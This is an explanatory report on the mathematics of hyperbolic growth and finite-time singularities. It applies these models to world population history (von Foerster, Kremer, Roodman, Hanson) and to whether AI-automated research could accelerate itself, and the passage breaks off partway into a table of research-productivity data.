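# Whether AI-assisted research could produce hyperbolic growth with a finite-time singularity

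## What is hyperbolic growth, and why does an exponent above one matter?

In hyperbolic growth, each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took. For example, a quantity might double in 25 years, then in 12.5, then in 6.25. If this pattern continued, infinitely many doublings would fit into 50 years, so the quantity would pass every finite level before a definite date, called a finite-time singularity. Exponential growth has no such date because every doubling takes equally long.

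Researchers have fitted hyperbolic curves to the long history of world population and output. The cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues did so for population in 1960, and their curve reached infinity in November 2026. The same mathematics is now used in a hypothesis about artificial intelligence. AI systems already do part of the research that produces better AI systems. If each improvement speeds up the search for the next one by enough, progress could keep accelerating even without additional people or chips. Whether the speedup is large enough depends on the exponent in a short growth equation.

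### The growth equation and its solutions

Let A stand for whatever is growing. It could be a population, or it could be the algorithmic efficiency of AI, which is the inverse of the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability. The equation is

dA/dt = k·A^m

The left side is how much A rises per unit of time, k is a constant that sets the pace, and m is the feedback exponent. Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate, k·A^(m−1). At m = 1, this rate is the same at every level of A. At m = 2, it doubles whenever A doubles. At m = 1.5, A has to quadruple before the rate doubles, and at m = 0.5, quadrupling A halves the rate.

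To solve the equation, collect the terms in A on one side, dA/A^m = k·dt, and integrate. Write A₀ for the starting level and g for the starting growth rate, which equals k·A₀^(m−1). For m = 1 the solution is the exponential A₀·e^(g·t). For any other m it is

A(t) = A₀·[1 − (m−1)·g·t]^(−1/(m−1))

When m is below 1, the square bracket grows with time and A rises roughly as a power of time: in a straight line at m = 0, as a square at m = 0.5. A never stops rising, but its percentage growth rate keeps falling. When m is above 1, the bracket shrinks instead, and it hits zero at

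t* = 1/((m−1)·g)

A is then one divided by zero, which is the singularity. *Deterministic versus stochastic aspects of superexponential population growth models* (Grosjean and Huillet, 2016) sorts population models with power-law rates the same way, into algebraic growth, exponential growth and explosion in finite time. Equations outside this power-law family can produce growth that overtakes every exponential without a singularity.

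Suppose A starts out growing at g = 2 per cent a year. It reaches x times its starting level after (1 − x^−(m−1))/((m−1)·g) years, which gives the following doubling times.

| m | First doubling | Second | Third | Singularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41.4 | 58.6 | 82.8 | none |
| 1 | 34.7 | 34.7 | 34.7 | none |
| 1.5 | 29.3 | 20.7 | 14.6 | year 100 |
| 2 | 25 | 12.5 | 6.25 | year 50 |

The curves are hard to tell apart at first. After 30 years, the exponential has multiplied A by 1.8 and the curve with m = 1.5 has multiplied it by 2.0, a gap that rough data could easily hide. After 90 years, the multiples are 6 for the exponential and 100 for the curve with m = 1.5.

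The formula for t* holds from any starting point, so the growth rate at any moment gives the time left before t*. With m = 1.5, growth reaches 20 per cent a year by year 90, which leaves 1/(0.5 × 0.20) = 10 years. The economist Robert Solow once made fun of this kind of prediction, saying that any growing quantity may eventually exceed any bound, but that it is quite another thing to claim it will exceed "any stated bound before Christmas". Roodman (2020) repeats the joke in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* but still takes the mathematics seriously.

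Dates computed in this way are sensitive to small changes in the exponent when it is near 1, because the formula divides by m − 1. With a starting growth rate of 2 per cent a year, an exponent of 1.1 puts the singularity 500 years away and an exponent of 1.01 puts it 5,000 years away. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studies a version of the equation in which improvements arrive at random times. It finds that randomness leaves the threshold at m = 1 but replaces the single date with a probability distribution. It also shows that if a forecaster's uncertainty about the exponent extends all the way down to 1, the average waiting time is infinite, even if the exponent is assumed to be above 1 and an explosion is therefore certain.

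The time to the singularity also depends on how the starting growth rate is defined. Purely as an illustration, Li and colleagues take m = 1.39 and a doubling time of 4.5 months for AI software. The singularity comes after 16.65 months if 4.5 months describes the growth rate at the first instant, and after 19 months if it is the actual length of the first doubling, during which growth is already accelerating.

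Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, gives von Foerster's explanation of why a real process would have an exponent m above 1, which is that its members interact. If two separate populations each grow at 2 per cent, their combined total also grows at 2 per cent, so exponential growth doesn't require any interaction between members. With m above 1, the merged population grows faster than its halves did apart, so the members must be helping one another, for instance by copying one another's inventions.

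Roodman's essay illustrates this with a toy economy that starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, investment raises every input to two units. Doubling the labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling the technology doubles it again, to four, because one discovery can serve the whole economy at once. The next generation adds four units to each input instead of one, so each input triples to six and output reaches 36. The increase in each input equals the square of its level, so this is the case m = 2 in generation-long steps.

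### Why a singularity marks the failure of the model

No one who works with these equations seems to expect any quantity to become infinite. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that any researcher in the field does, and according to Li and colleagues, the leading recent review of AI-driven acceleration treats "infinite progress in finite time" as the point where the model breaks down. Modellers instead read t* as the date before which something the equation leaves out has to become important.

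Several things could stop growth before it reaches a singularity. The technology level A may have a ceiling, such as the best performance any software could get from a given chip. A resource may run out. When Roodman added a natural endowment that economic activity depletes, the simulated economy took off and then collapsed. Innovations also take time to spread, whereas calculus represents them as infinitely many infinitely small steps. Roodman quotes Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who wrote that singularities do not occur in nature but "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime".

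A model can describe the years before its singularity very well even if it fails at the singularity itself. Similarly, an exponential curve is a good description of bacteria multiplying in a dish on the first day, even though crowding later slows them. Ord models a similar slowdown in faster-than-exponential growth by subtracting a damping term that starts small and grows with A, so that the curve levels off.

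In the worked example, m = 1.5 and growth starts at 2 per cent a year. Suppose damping stops A at a million times its starting level. The undamped curve reaches ten thousand times the starting level in year 99, and at that level damping still removes only about a thousandth of the growth rate. So the hyperbola is close to right until the last year before its singularity. But if the ceiling is only four times the starting level, damping removes more than a third of the growth rate by the first doubling, and hardly any acceleration would be visible. A singularity is therefore no reason to reject a fitted model, but the fit is not evidence of how high the ceiling is.

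Ord adds an exception, which is that some measures can go to infinity without anything remarkable happening. If A is the average time that a system works between mistakes, A becomes infinite when the system stops making mistakes, but the percentage of correct answers only reaches 100. The singularity comes from the choice of measure. This matters for AI because researchers track some abilities by the length of task that a system can complete.

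### From research effort to the exponent

The growth equation treats A as though it improved itself. In practice research improves it, and the standard way to put research into the model is the idea production function, which recent work on AI takes from the economist Charles Jones (1995):

dA/dt = k·R^λ·A^(1−β)

R is research effort, the combined work of people and machines. The parameter λ, or returns to effort, is the percentage by which the rate of discovery rises at a given moment when effort rises by 1 per cent. It is usually below 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's results and get in one another's way, which economists call stepping on toes.

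The parameter β, or rising difficulty, measures how fast progress gets harder as technology advances. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives examples from AI. Developers have already removed duplicated text from their training data and corrected the balance between model size and the amount of training data. They can make each of those gains only once, so the next gain takes more effort.

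If R is constant, the function becomes the growth equation with m = 1 − β. Since β is positive, m is below 1, so a fixed team of researchers improves technology at a declining percentage rate. Jones argues that technology has nevertheless grown at a steady rate because the number of researchers kept rising.

If effort R is constant, the solution of the idea production function is A^β = A₀^β + β·k·R^λ·t. Once enough time has passed for the starting level of technology to stop mattering, A is proportional to R^(λ/β). A permanent 1 per cent increase in effort therefore raises technology by λ/β per cent in the long run. We call λ/β the returns ratio, r. For example, if λ = 0.8 and β = 0.5, r is 1.6.

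Now let the technology feed back into the effort. Suppose that a 1 per cent improvement in A raises research effort by s per cent, so that R is proportional to A^s. Call s the pass-through. If AI gives no help, s is 0. If s is 0.5, a doubling of A raises research effort by about 41 per cent. Putting A^s in place of R turns the idea production function into

dA/dt = constant × A^(1 − β + λ·s)

and so

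m = 1 − β + λ·s

The exponent exceeds 1 exactly when λ·s is greater than β. Dividing by β turns this into

r·s > 1

This inequality determines whether progress can accelerate by itself. In Tadepalli's account, each doubling of research effort produces some number of doublings in the supply of automated research. If that number is above one, each doubling supplies more than the next doubling of effort requires. If it is below one, each round of progress supplies less than the next round requires.

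With no AI help, m = 1 − β, as before. At the other extreme, AI does all the research on a fixed stock of hardware. Research labour is then computing power multiplied by the efficiency with which software uses it, so doubling efficiency doubles the automated workforce. This means s = 1 and m = 1 + λ − β, so the condition reduces to r > 1. In this case, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), progress fades over time when r is below 1, continues at the same rate when r equals 1, and accelerates when r is above 1.

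Ord points out that full automation in this sense gives an explosion of labour, in which the number of copies of a researcher keeps growing but their intelligence does not. He regards the result as something like a lower bound, because the automated workforce could also work on making itself more intelligent.

Most of the practical interest is in partial automation. With λ = 0.8 and β = 0.5, m rises from 0.5 with no AI help to 1.3 with full automation, and it crosses 1 when s reaches 0.625, which is 1/r. So a field with r = 1.6 could begin to accelerate well before full automation. In a field with r = 0.9, even full automation on fixed hardware would leave m below 1.

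The pass-through, s, is the percentage increase in research effort from a 1 per cent improvement in algorithmic efficiency, not the share of research that AI does. AI systems could write nearly all of a laboratory's code, but making them 1 per cent more efficient would add almost nothing to research effort if the laboratory was waiting for something else. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, split s into two parts: how much algorithmic efficiency raises AI capabilities, and how much those capabilities raise research effort. If 1 per cent more algorithmic efficiency adds 0.5 per cent to capabilities, and 1 per cent more capability adds 0.8 per cent to research effort, then s is 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.4, and r would have to be above 2.5.

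Cunningham and colleagues also warn that any of these elasticities can change. A laboratory can pass the threshold while AI is improving the parts of the work it is good at, then fall back below it once those parts are easy and the others limit progress. They call this a growth spurt. The inequality r·s > 1 is therefore best read as describing the present. It predicts hyperbolic growth only if r and s are also assumed to stay constant.

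AI progress need not be slowing down when the exponent is below 1. The derivation holds people and chips fixed, but AI companies keep adding both. When r·s > 1, acceleration is self-sustaining, meaning the growth rate rises even when outside inputs do not.

Technology has no natural unit, and the exponent depends on the scale used to measure it. If one researcher records A and another records its square, the second researcher's growth rate g is twice as large, while β, s and m − 1 are each half as large. The product r·s and the date t* are the same for both. Tadepalli makes a related point that data can identify combined ratios of this kind but not λ and β separately. Whether m is above or below 1 is therefore more informative than its exact value, unless researchers agree on what A measures.

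The literature uses several notations for all this, and the letter r is a particular trap.

| Work | Notation | In the terms used here |
|---|---|---|
| Roodman | exponent 1 + B | m = 1 + B |
| Ord | exponent r | m = Ord's r |
| Cunningham and colleagues | total elasticity of dA/dt with respect to A | m = total elasticity |
| Li and colleagues | exponent 1 + ε | m = 1 + ε |
| Chan and colleagues | r = λ/β, after full automation | m = 1 + β·(r − 1) |

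If Ord's r is 1.2, the exponent m is also 1.2. If the r used by Chan and colleagues is 1.2 and β is 0.5, m is 1.1. Under either definition, r and m are on the same side of 1, provided that automation is complete.

### The premise that Good left out

In 1965, before any of these models existed, the British mathematician I. J. Good argued in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* that machines might improve themselves explosively. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human in all intellectual activities. He reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

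Good's steps establish that each machine can build a better one, but not how much better, or how much harder the next step will be. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10 per cent better, that successor designs one that is 5 per cent better, and the gain keeps halving. Every machine improves on its designer, but the sequence levels off about 21 per cent above the first machine.

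The explosion can fail even if the gains never run out. Suppose AI does all the research, with λ = 0.4 and β = 0.5, so that r is 0.8 and m is 0.9. Technology then rises without limit, but each doubling takes about 7 per cent longer than the one before. Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow therefore holds only if r is above 1, or, where AI does only part of the work, if r·s is above 1. Cunningham and colleagues similarly object that diminishing returns or bottlenecks could prevent the explosion even after full automation. Eliezer Yudkowsky opens his own study of the question with Good's paragraph, under a heading that includes "Growth Rates of Cognitive Reinvestment", and calls the subject an open problem.

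Some of the disagreement is about what "explosion" means. Cunningham and colleagues reserve "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that reach infinity in finite time, which in the power-law model means m above 1. Chan and colleagues use it for any AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less, which could happen without a singularity. Ord gives the example of automation that makes research ten times faster once but doesn't change the shape of the curve. Society would then have to absorb a decade of progress every year, with m no higher than before.

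## Did world population and output grow hyperbolically, and why did the acceleration stop?

Estimates of world population and output go back a million years, making them the longest record for testing the growth equation. In both series, growth sped up as the totals got larger, until the acceleration ended in the 1960s. Researchers disagree about whether the earlier record follows a hyperbola or only a few large jumps, but they largely agree on why population growth stopped accelerating.

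### The doomsday curve of 1960

In their 1960 *Science* article "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026", Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted the solution of the growth equation with m above 1 to population estimates spanning about 2,000 years. In that solution, population is proportional to (t* − t)^(−1/(m−1)), where t* − t is the time left before the singularity. Population plotted against the time left is a straight line on logarithmic axes, so for a chosen t*, a simple regression gives the exponent and the constant of proportionality.

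It is unclear how the three authors did the calculation in the age of the slide rule. Roodman thinks they most likely chose the date somewhat informally and then fitted the line by ordinary least squares. He takes the choice of a Friday the 13th as a joke. In a comment on Garfinkel's online essay *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity* (2020), Roodman gives the three authors' exponent as m = 2.

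With m = 2, population equals a constant divided by the number of years left. The table compares such a curve with the population estimates in Roodman's paper. The curve is a reconstruction that ends on 13 November 2026 and passes through the actual population of 1960, so it may differ slightly from the original fit.

| Year | Curve with m = 2 (millions) | Estimated population (millions) |
|---|---|---|
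| 1 | 100 | 168 |
| 1000 | 198 | 265 |
| 1500 | 386 | 438 |
| 1700 | 622 | 603 |
| 1820 | 983 | 1,042 |
| 1900 | 1,603 | 1,563 |
| 1960 | 3,042 | 3,042 |
| 1980 | 4,340 | 4,440 |
| 2000 | 7,570 | 6,077 |
| 2019 | 25,850 | 7,620 |

From 1500 to 1980, the curve stays within about 15 per cent of the population estimates, and its 1980 value was a successful forecast made twenty years ahead. After 1980, the curve fails badly. For early October 2026, five weeks before its singularity, it gives a population of about two trillion. If the population had kept growing at its 2019 rate of 1.1 per cent a year, it would now be about 8.2 billion.

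The curve's failure is clearest in growth rates. When m is 2, the growth rate is one divided by the number of years left before the singularity, so the curve implied growth of 1.5 per cent a year in 1960, 3.7 per cent in 2000 and 12.7 per cent in 2019. Actual growth briefly exceeded the curve's rate in the 1960s and then fell.

### Kremer's loop of people and ideas

Von Foerster and his colleagues argued that m exceeds 1 when people interact, for example by copying innovations. The economist Michael Kremer built a full economic model of such a process in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). In his model, more people produce more ideas, ideas raise output, and more output feeds more people. This loop can accelerate because inventing something costs the same however many people use it.

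The hyperbola follows from three assumptions. The first is about production. Output depends on technology A, population p and a fixed amount of land, which Kremer sets equal to 1:

Y = A·p^α

Here α is below 1 because each farmer added to the same land raises output by less than the one before. Output per person, A·p^(α−1), therefore falls as population rises.

The next assumption comes from Thomas Malthus. Population grows when income per person is above a subsistence level ȳ and shrinks when it is below. If population adjusts quickly, income stays at ȳ, and solving A·p^(α−1) = ȳ for p gives

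p = (A/ȳ)^(1/(1−α))

The quantity 1−α is land's share of output. Kremer suggests one third as a generous estimate. In that case, a 1 per cent improvement in technology supports about 3 per cent more people.

Finally, Kremer assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something, regardless of how many others there are. If c is research productivity per person, technology grows at the rate c·p. Because p is proportional to A^(1/(1−α)), population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology, at the rate c·p/(1−α). Multiplying by p gives

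dp/dt = [c/(1−α)]·p²

This is the growth equation with m = 2, the exponent of the doomsday curve.

The assumption about ideas is strong because it means inventions never get harder to find. Kremer also considers Charles Jones's more general version, in which they can get harder to find. In the notation of the idea production function, technology then grows at the rate c·p·A^(−β), and the exponent for population becomes m = 2 − (1−α)·β. If β is 1, each invention adds a fixed absolute amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage. With land's share at one third, m falls to about 1.67, so population still grows hyperbolically.

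In Kremer's model the researchers are the whole population, so the pass-through s is 1/(1−α), or 3. With λ = 1, the condition r·s > 1 holds as long as β is below 3. Growth could therefore keep accelerating even as inventing became much harder, because each improvement in farming supported many more potential inventors.

However, the loop does not have to end in a singularity. In 1988, the demographer Ronald Lee published a model with the same basic ingredients but different equations. According to Roodman, its solutions are double exponentials (exponentials of an exponential), which grow ever faster yet stay finite at every date. Kremer's choice of production function reintroduced the singularity.

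### Kremer's tests

Kremer first tested the prediction that the growth rate of population is proportional to its level. In his figures, the world had about 4 million people in 10,000 BCE and was growing by 0.0045 per cent a year. By 1500 it had 425 million people and was growing by 0.25 per cent a year. In 1960 it had 3 billion and was growing by 2 per cent. Between 1500 and 1960, population rose about sevenfold and its growth rate about eightfold, which is close to the prediction. But growth stopped in the thirteenth century, which Kremer links to the Mongol invasions, turned negative with the Black Death, and stopped again in the first half of the seventeenth century.

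For the statistical test, Kremer regressed the growth rate between successive observations on the population level. Roodman reports that the series up to 1960 gives a scale effect B of 1.22 (standard error 0.11), so the exponent m = 1 + B is about 2.2. Another of Kremer's regressions gives a B of 1.03, or an exponent of about 2.

Population, technology, trade and literacy all rose over ten thousand years, so a correlation like this could make almost any of them appear to drive the others. Comparing modern countries doesn't solve this problem, because ideas cross borders. Kremer's example is Belgium, which had fewer people than Zaire but could use technology invented by at least as many people.

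Kremer therefore compared societies that had no technological contact, such as the Americas and Eurasia before European ships crossed the Atlantic. If larger populations produce more ideas, the societies that started with more people should advance faster. He found that societies with larger initial populations did have faster growth in both technology and population.

Comparing isolated societies gives better evidence about causes than the time series does, because a worldwide trend can't explain why one isolated society outpaced another. But only a few land masses were isolated for long enough, and larger ones may also have had other advantages, such as more species to domesticate. The comparison is also better evidence for the direction of the effect than for the size of m.

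India and China seem to count against the theory, since both had huge populations but low research output in the modern period. Kremer answers that poverty may make each person less likely to invent. He calculates that, if land's share of output is one third, a population increase not caused by better technology would lower incomes enough to reduce total invention only if each person's chance of inventing something rose faster than the cube of income. Over long periods, he argues, population grew because technology had improved, so population growth did not make people poorer.

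### Roodman's model of random growth

Kremer's regression has a technical weakness. It assigns a separate random error to each interval between observations, but a shock in one decade also changes growth in the next. If a plague kills a tenth of the population, there are fewer people to have ideas, and the takeoff comes later. Roodman wrote a paper in 2020, which he posted as a preprint in May 2026, to model this properly. Using his variable Y for gross world product, which is the total output of all economies, the equation has the form

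dY = (a·Y^m + δ·Y)·dt + random shocks

The first term is the familiar growth equation. The second allows for steady depreciation, such as lost skills or worn-out buildings. The shocks arrive continuously, and each one changes the level from which later growth starts. Mathematicians call such a process a diffusion.

Roodman chose the size of the shocks so that the equation has an exact solution. For any starting value, the solution gives the probability of each later value, and he picked the parameters that make the observed history most likely. To check the method, he generated artificial histories with a known scale effect of 0.55. His estimates from these histories had a standard deviation of 0.05, compared with 0.14 for a regression like Kremer's. He acknowledges that tying the shocks to the exponent, which makes the exact solution possible, may misstate how random economic history was.

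The series begins in 10,000 BCE with 4 million people and output of $1.6 billion in 1990 prices, assuming a subsistence income of $400 per person. It ends in 2019 with output of $73.6 trillion. The early population figures come from the same atlas Kremer used, and income per person barely changes for most of the series. The output series therefore mainly reflects population until about 1800, so its acceleration before then does not independently confirm Kremer's result.

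Roodman's preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, which makes m about 1.55. At this exponent, the growth rate doubles each time output rises by a factor of about 3.5. A statistical test decisively rejects a version of the model that allows only exponential growth. Half of the simulated paths starting from 2019 reach infinity by 2047, with a 95 per cent range of 16 years either way. Other choices of data change the results as follows.

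| Series | m | Median year of singularity |
|---|---|---|
| Output since 10,000 BCE, one figure per decade after 1950 (preferred) | 1.55 | 2047 |
| Output since 10,000 BCE, annual figures after 1950 | 1.43 | 2073 |
| Output since 1 million BCE, one figure per decade after 1950 | 1.63 | 2041 |
| Output since 1 million BCE, annual figures after 1950 | 1.52 | 2060 |
| Population since 10,000 BCE, one figure per decade after 1950 | 1.56 | 2175 |

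All of these exponents are above 1. However, the exponent for population is about 1.56, while Kremer's method gave 2 or more from largely the same ancient figures. The evidence therefore supports an exponent above 1 more firmly than it supports any particular value. Roodman also raised and lowered the old data by their estimated margins of error, which moved the preferred exponent only between 1.49 and 1.62. But this shifted all the early figures in the same direction, so it doesn't test what happens if some are too high and others too low.

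Under the model, the chance that output never reaches infinity is about 1 in 10^69. This figure accounts only for randomness within the fitted equation and assumes the equation is correct, but recent growth suggests it is wrong.

Roodman tested the model by fitting it to data up to a given date and simulating what should come next. Actual output in 1820 was higher than in 95 per cent of the paths simulated from earlier data. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even though the data used for those simulations included the start of the industrial revolution. Since 1990, output has always been low compared with the simulated paths. These highs and lows come in runs, whereas they would be scattered at random if the model were right.

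The formula for t* gives the size of the recent shortfall in growth. With m = 1.55, a singularity in 2047, 28 years after 2019, requires a 2019 growth rate of 1/(0.55 × 28), or about 6.5 per cent a year. World output grew by 2.9 per cent that year. At that starting rate and with the same exponent, the singularity would be about 63 years away. A singularity in 2047 therefore depends on growth first returning to a path it left decades ago.

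### Smooth acceleration or a few jumps

The runs of high and low readings would make sense if growth had risen in steps. The economist Robin Hanson proposed such a history in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), which describes two million years of world output as a succession of exponential phases he calls hunting, farming and industry.

In its simplest form, the model is a sum of exponentials that all grow from the start. The fastest ones start out tiny, so each dominates the total only after it overtakes the slower ones. The May 2000 revision of Hanson (1998) has four terms. The hunting economy doubles every 230,000 years. Farming, which doubles every 860 years, overtakes it around 4700 BCE. A third term with a doubling time of 58 years takes over in 1730, and industry, with a doubling time of 15 years, follows in 1903. The model's average error is 1.8 per cent,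 compared with 10 per cent for the best-fitting hyperbola, which reaches infinity in 2004.

The better fit of the four exponentials is less impressive because they have eight adjustable numbers, a starting size and a growth rate for each, while a hyperbola has three. Hanson is unsure what the 58-year phase was and suspects that it smooths the transition from farming to industry. He prefers a version with three phases and an adjustable speed of transition, but it has just as many adjustable numbers.

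Over a long enough period, Hanson's steps resemble a hyperbola. He finds that in each phase, world output multiplied by a few hundred and grew about a hundred times faster than in the phase before. If output rises 300-fold while its growth rate rises 100-fold, the growth rate is on average proportional to output to the power 0.8, as in a hyperbola with m = 1.8.

Hyperbolic growth should keep speeding up, whereas growth in a sum of exponentials settles at the rate of the fastest term unless a new phase begins, which the equation does not imply. Hanson extrapolated from two or three past transitions, which he thought weakly suggested another within a century, with output then doubling in days or weeks.

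Ben Garfinkel (2020) found very little evidence that growth was hyperbolic, with the growth rate proportional to the size of the economy, from the beginning of agriculture to the twentieth century. As far as he could tell, Kremer's estimates for 10,000 BCE to 400 BCE ultimately derive from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. The archaeological data he considered more reliable were at least weakly in tension with hyperbolic growth. He concluded that a single transition around the industrial revolution explains the record at least as well as a hyperbola does.

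The early acceleration in Kremer's population figures depends on an uncertain estimate for the year 1. His figures rise from 4 million in 10,000 BCE to 170 million in the year 1 and 425 million in 1500, so the average doubling time falls from about 1,850 years in the first period to 1,130 years in the second. If the population in the year 1 was really 255 million, 1.5 times his estimate, the doubling time instead rises from about 1,670 to 2,030 years, meaning that growth slowed. An error of that size is quite possible, since Roodman adopts an uncertainty range of plus or minus 75 per cent for the year 1.

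Garfinkel also criticised the explanation. Based on some reading on the history of agriculture, he suspects Kremer's model overstates how much innovation drove early growth. He adds that the model may no longer predict hyperbolic growth if a key parameter is estimated from more recent data. Rising difficulty could have this effect, because in the version with land's share at one third, a β above 3 would bring m below 1.

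Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who commented on the essay, accepted that the population figures for the years 1 to 1500 are very noisy. He thought this noise should make everyone less certain, but that it did not favour jumps over smooth acceleration. The data after 1500 are much better, and in his view they show continuous acceleration, which a series of three exponentials fits very badly. He also objected to choosing breakpoints after looking at the data, because two unrelated curves spliced together can match almost any bumpy series.

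Roodman also replied, arguing chiefly that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether B equals 1, while the question in the essay's title depends on whether B is above 0. A series with B = 0.55 would fail Garfinkel's test and still head for a singularity. He also argued that claims about which curve fits better mean little until someone specifies how the errors should behave. A wrong curve leaves long runs of errors in one direction, which a statistical test can detect.

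Roodman conceded that it was quite plausible that growth accelerates in jumps, and he gave significant weight to the possibility that all the jumps are in the past. But he noted that Hanson's sequence also ends in a singularity if it continues, because each phase is so much shorter than the last that infinitely many would fit into a finite time. This requires an endless supply of new phases, and there is no evidence for that in the past. He had also seen no simple set of equations that produces growth in jumps, whereas Kremer's loop produces a hyperbola from a few assumptions.

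Another possible shape is a series of straight lines. In *Additive Growth*, Philippon (2022) finds that productivity rises by constant amounts instead of constant percentages, and that the size of these increments changed occasionally in the distant past. In the growth equation, m would be 0 between those changes.

Growth is far faster now than it was in ancient times. Errors in the early figures could not plausibly account for the difference between doubling in a thousand years or more and doubling in 35, so the average exponent over the whole period was above 1. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* similarly calls the data a reasonable but ambiguous fit to accelerating growth. The evidence that the exponent was constant is much weaker, and a forecast that extends the hyperbola depends on a constant exponent.

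### How the loop broke

World population growth peaked at 2.1 per cent a year in 1968. By 2020 it had fallen to about 1 per cent, and even the high variant of the United Nations projections that Roodman cites has it falling to 0.7 per cent by 2100. Growth slowed because fertility fell, from an average of 4.97 children per woman at 1950–55 birth rates to 2.47 at 2015–20 rates. Demographers call this shift to smaller families, which follows a fall in death rates, the demographic transition.

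Kremer's model explains how accelerating technology could raise income per person. In the model's simple form, population adjusts to technology at once, so income never rises above subsistence. If land's share of output is one third, population must grow three times as fast as technology to keep income there. When technology improved by 0.05 per cent a year, population only had to grow by 0.15 per cent, which was easy. If technology improves by 2 per cent a year, population would have to grow by 6 per cent. People don't have enough children for that, so income per person starts to rise.

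Historical estimates show that world population grew about 260-fold from 10,000 BCE to 1820, while income per person less than doubled, from $400 to $712. From 1820 to 2019, population grew about sevenfold and income per person almost fourteenfold.

The loop depended on people using additional output to support larger families, and they stopped doing so once they were rich enough. The economist Oded Galor, whose account Roodman follows, argues that technological progress raised the value of education, so parents chose to have fewer children and invest more in each. When Kremer adds the assumption that population growth declines at high incomes, population growth in his model also peaks and then falls.

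The pass-through s fell from about 3 to roughly zero, or below zero where richer parents had fewer children. With s at zero, the exponent m drops to 1 − β, and technology can keep improving at a steady rate only if the number of researchers grows for some other reason. In the version Kremer takes from Jones, technology eventually grows at the population growth rate divided by β. If β is 0.5 and population grows by 1 per cent a year, technology grows by 2 per cent a year. If population stops growing, technological growth fades towards zero.

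Growth in world output slowed too, though less than this account might suggest. In Roodman's figures, output grew 5.0 per cent a year in the 1960s, 3.1 per cent in the 1980s and 1990s, and 3.6 per cent from 2010 to 2019. Slower population growth accounts for a little over half of the decline between the 1960s and the 2010s. The rest came from slower growth in income per person, which the fall in births doesn't directly explain.

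Higher output can still support more research, because richer societies can spend more on laboratories and training even if they have no more people. This may partly explain why growth has held up in rich countries. In the United States, income per person has grown by about 1.7 per cent a year since 1820, while population growth fell from 2.9 per cent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 per cent in the 2010s. Roodman finds such steadiness harder to explain than acceleration, and does not rule out that it is a temporary pause. But in the half century after population growth peaked, higher spending on human researchers did not restart the acceleration of world output.

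### A loop that runs through machines

AI could replace the broken link between rising output and a growing number of researchers. Human researchers have to be raised and educated, and people may prefer to have fewer children however rich they become, but a society can add AI researchers by building chips and running more copies. According to Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, standard growth models typically predict explosive growth once capital can substitute very effectively for labour. More capital then produces more output, which pays for more capital, regardless of how many children people choose to have.

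The history of population gives this argument some support because it is consistent with the claim that growth accelerates when output reliably produces more of whatever generates ideas. Kremer's comparison of isolated societies also suggests that the number of inventors mattered. Population history shows, too, that an economy can stay on an accelerating path for centuries, through wars and plagues, without a planner keeping it there.

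But the historical exponent can't be applied to AI, because both r and s would be different. The pass-through, s, was 3 in farming, where a small improvement in technology fed many more people from the same land. For AI that does all the research on fixed hardware, s is only 1. The returns ratio, r, in Kremer's model describes the technology of the whole economy, from ploughs to medicine, and we can't infer from it how quickly improvements to AI software get harder to find. An exponent of 1.55 for world output over twelve thousand years is therefore consistent with an AI loop above or below the threshold.

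A good fit to past data also doesn't show when growth will depart from the curve. When von Foerster and his colleagues published their curve, it had tracked world population closely for more than four centuries. Population growth peaked eight years later, when the world had fewer than four billion people, because people began to want fewer children. A feedback loop that runs through machines would not depend on that choice, but it would depend on other things, such as the supply of chips and progress on the tasks that AI can't yet do. Any of these could weaken the loop while the curve still fit the data.

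## Has research by humans alone shown accelerating returns?

Research by humans alone has not shown accelerating returns. In most of the data economists have collected, a fixed amount of research effort produces progress at a falling percentage rate, so the exponent m for human research without feedback is below 1. Kremer's loop of people and ideas could still accelerate because better technology kept increasing the number of potential inventors.

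Without such a loop, research would follow a hyperbola only if a fixed team improved technology by a larger percentage every year. This would require β in the idea production function to be negative, meaning that each discovery makes the next one easier. Economists' disagreement is mostly about how far β is above zero, and whether the available measures of progress are good enough to tell.

### More researchers, the same growth

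In 1990, the economist Paul Romer published a model in which technology's growth rate is proportional to research effort. This is the idea production function with λ = 1 and β = 0. A constant number of researchers then produces constant percentage growth forever, and doubling their number doubles the growth rate.

Charles Jones compared this prediction with the data in 1995. The number of American scientists and engineers doing research and development (R&D) rose about fivefold between 1950 and the late 1980s, so under Romer's model, annual growth of 2 per cent should have risen to 10 per cent. But total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital don't explain, kept growing at a roughly constant rate.

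Jones's explanation was that β is above zero, so steady growth needs ever more researchers. The growth rate, k·R^λ·A^(−β), stays constant only if R^λ rises as fast as A^β, which gives a simple rule:

growth rate of technology = r × growth rate of research effort

To reconcile Romer's assumption with the data, other economists proposed that a larger economy makes more kinds of products, so total research effort can rise while the effort per product stays the same. A team of fixed size working on one product might then still improve it by a constant percentage every year. Data on individual products can rule this out, although national statistics can't.

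### What Bloom and colleagues measured

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) assembled such data in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They define research productivity as the growth rate of some measure of progress divided by the effective number of researchers. They usually estimate the effective number of researchers by dividing R&D spending by the average wage of highly educated workers. If a company hires less able scientists at lower pay, its effective number of researchers therefore rises by less than its headcount.

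| Case | Measure of progress | Research productivity |
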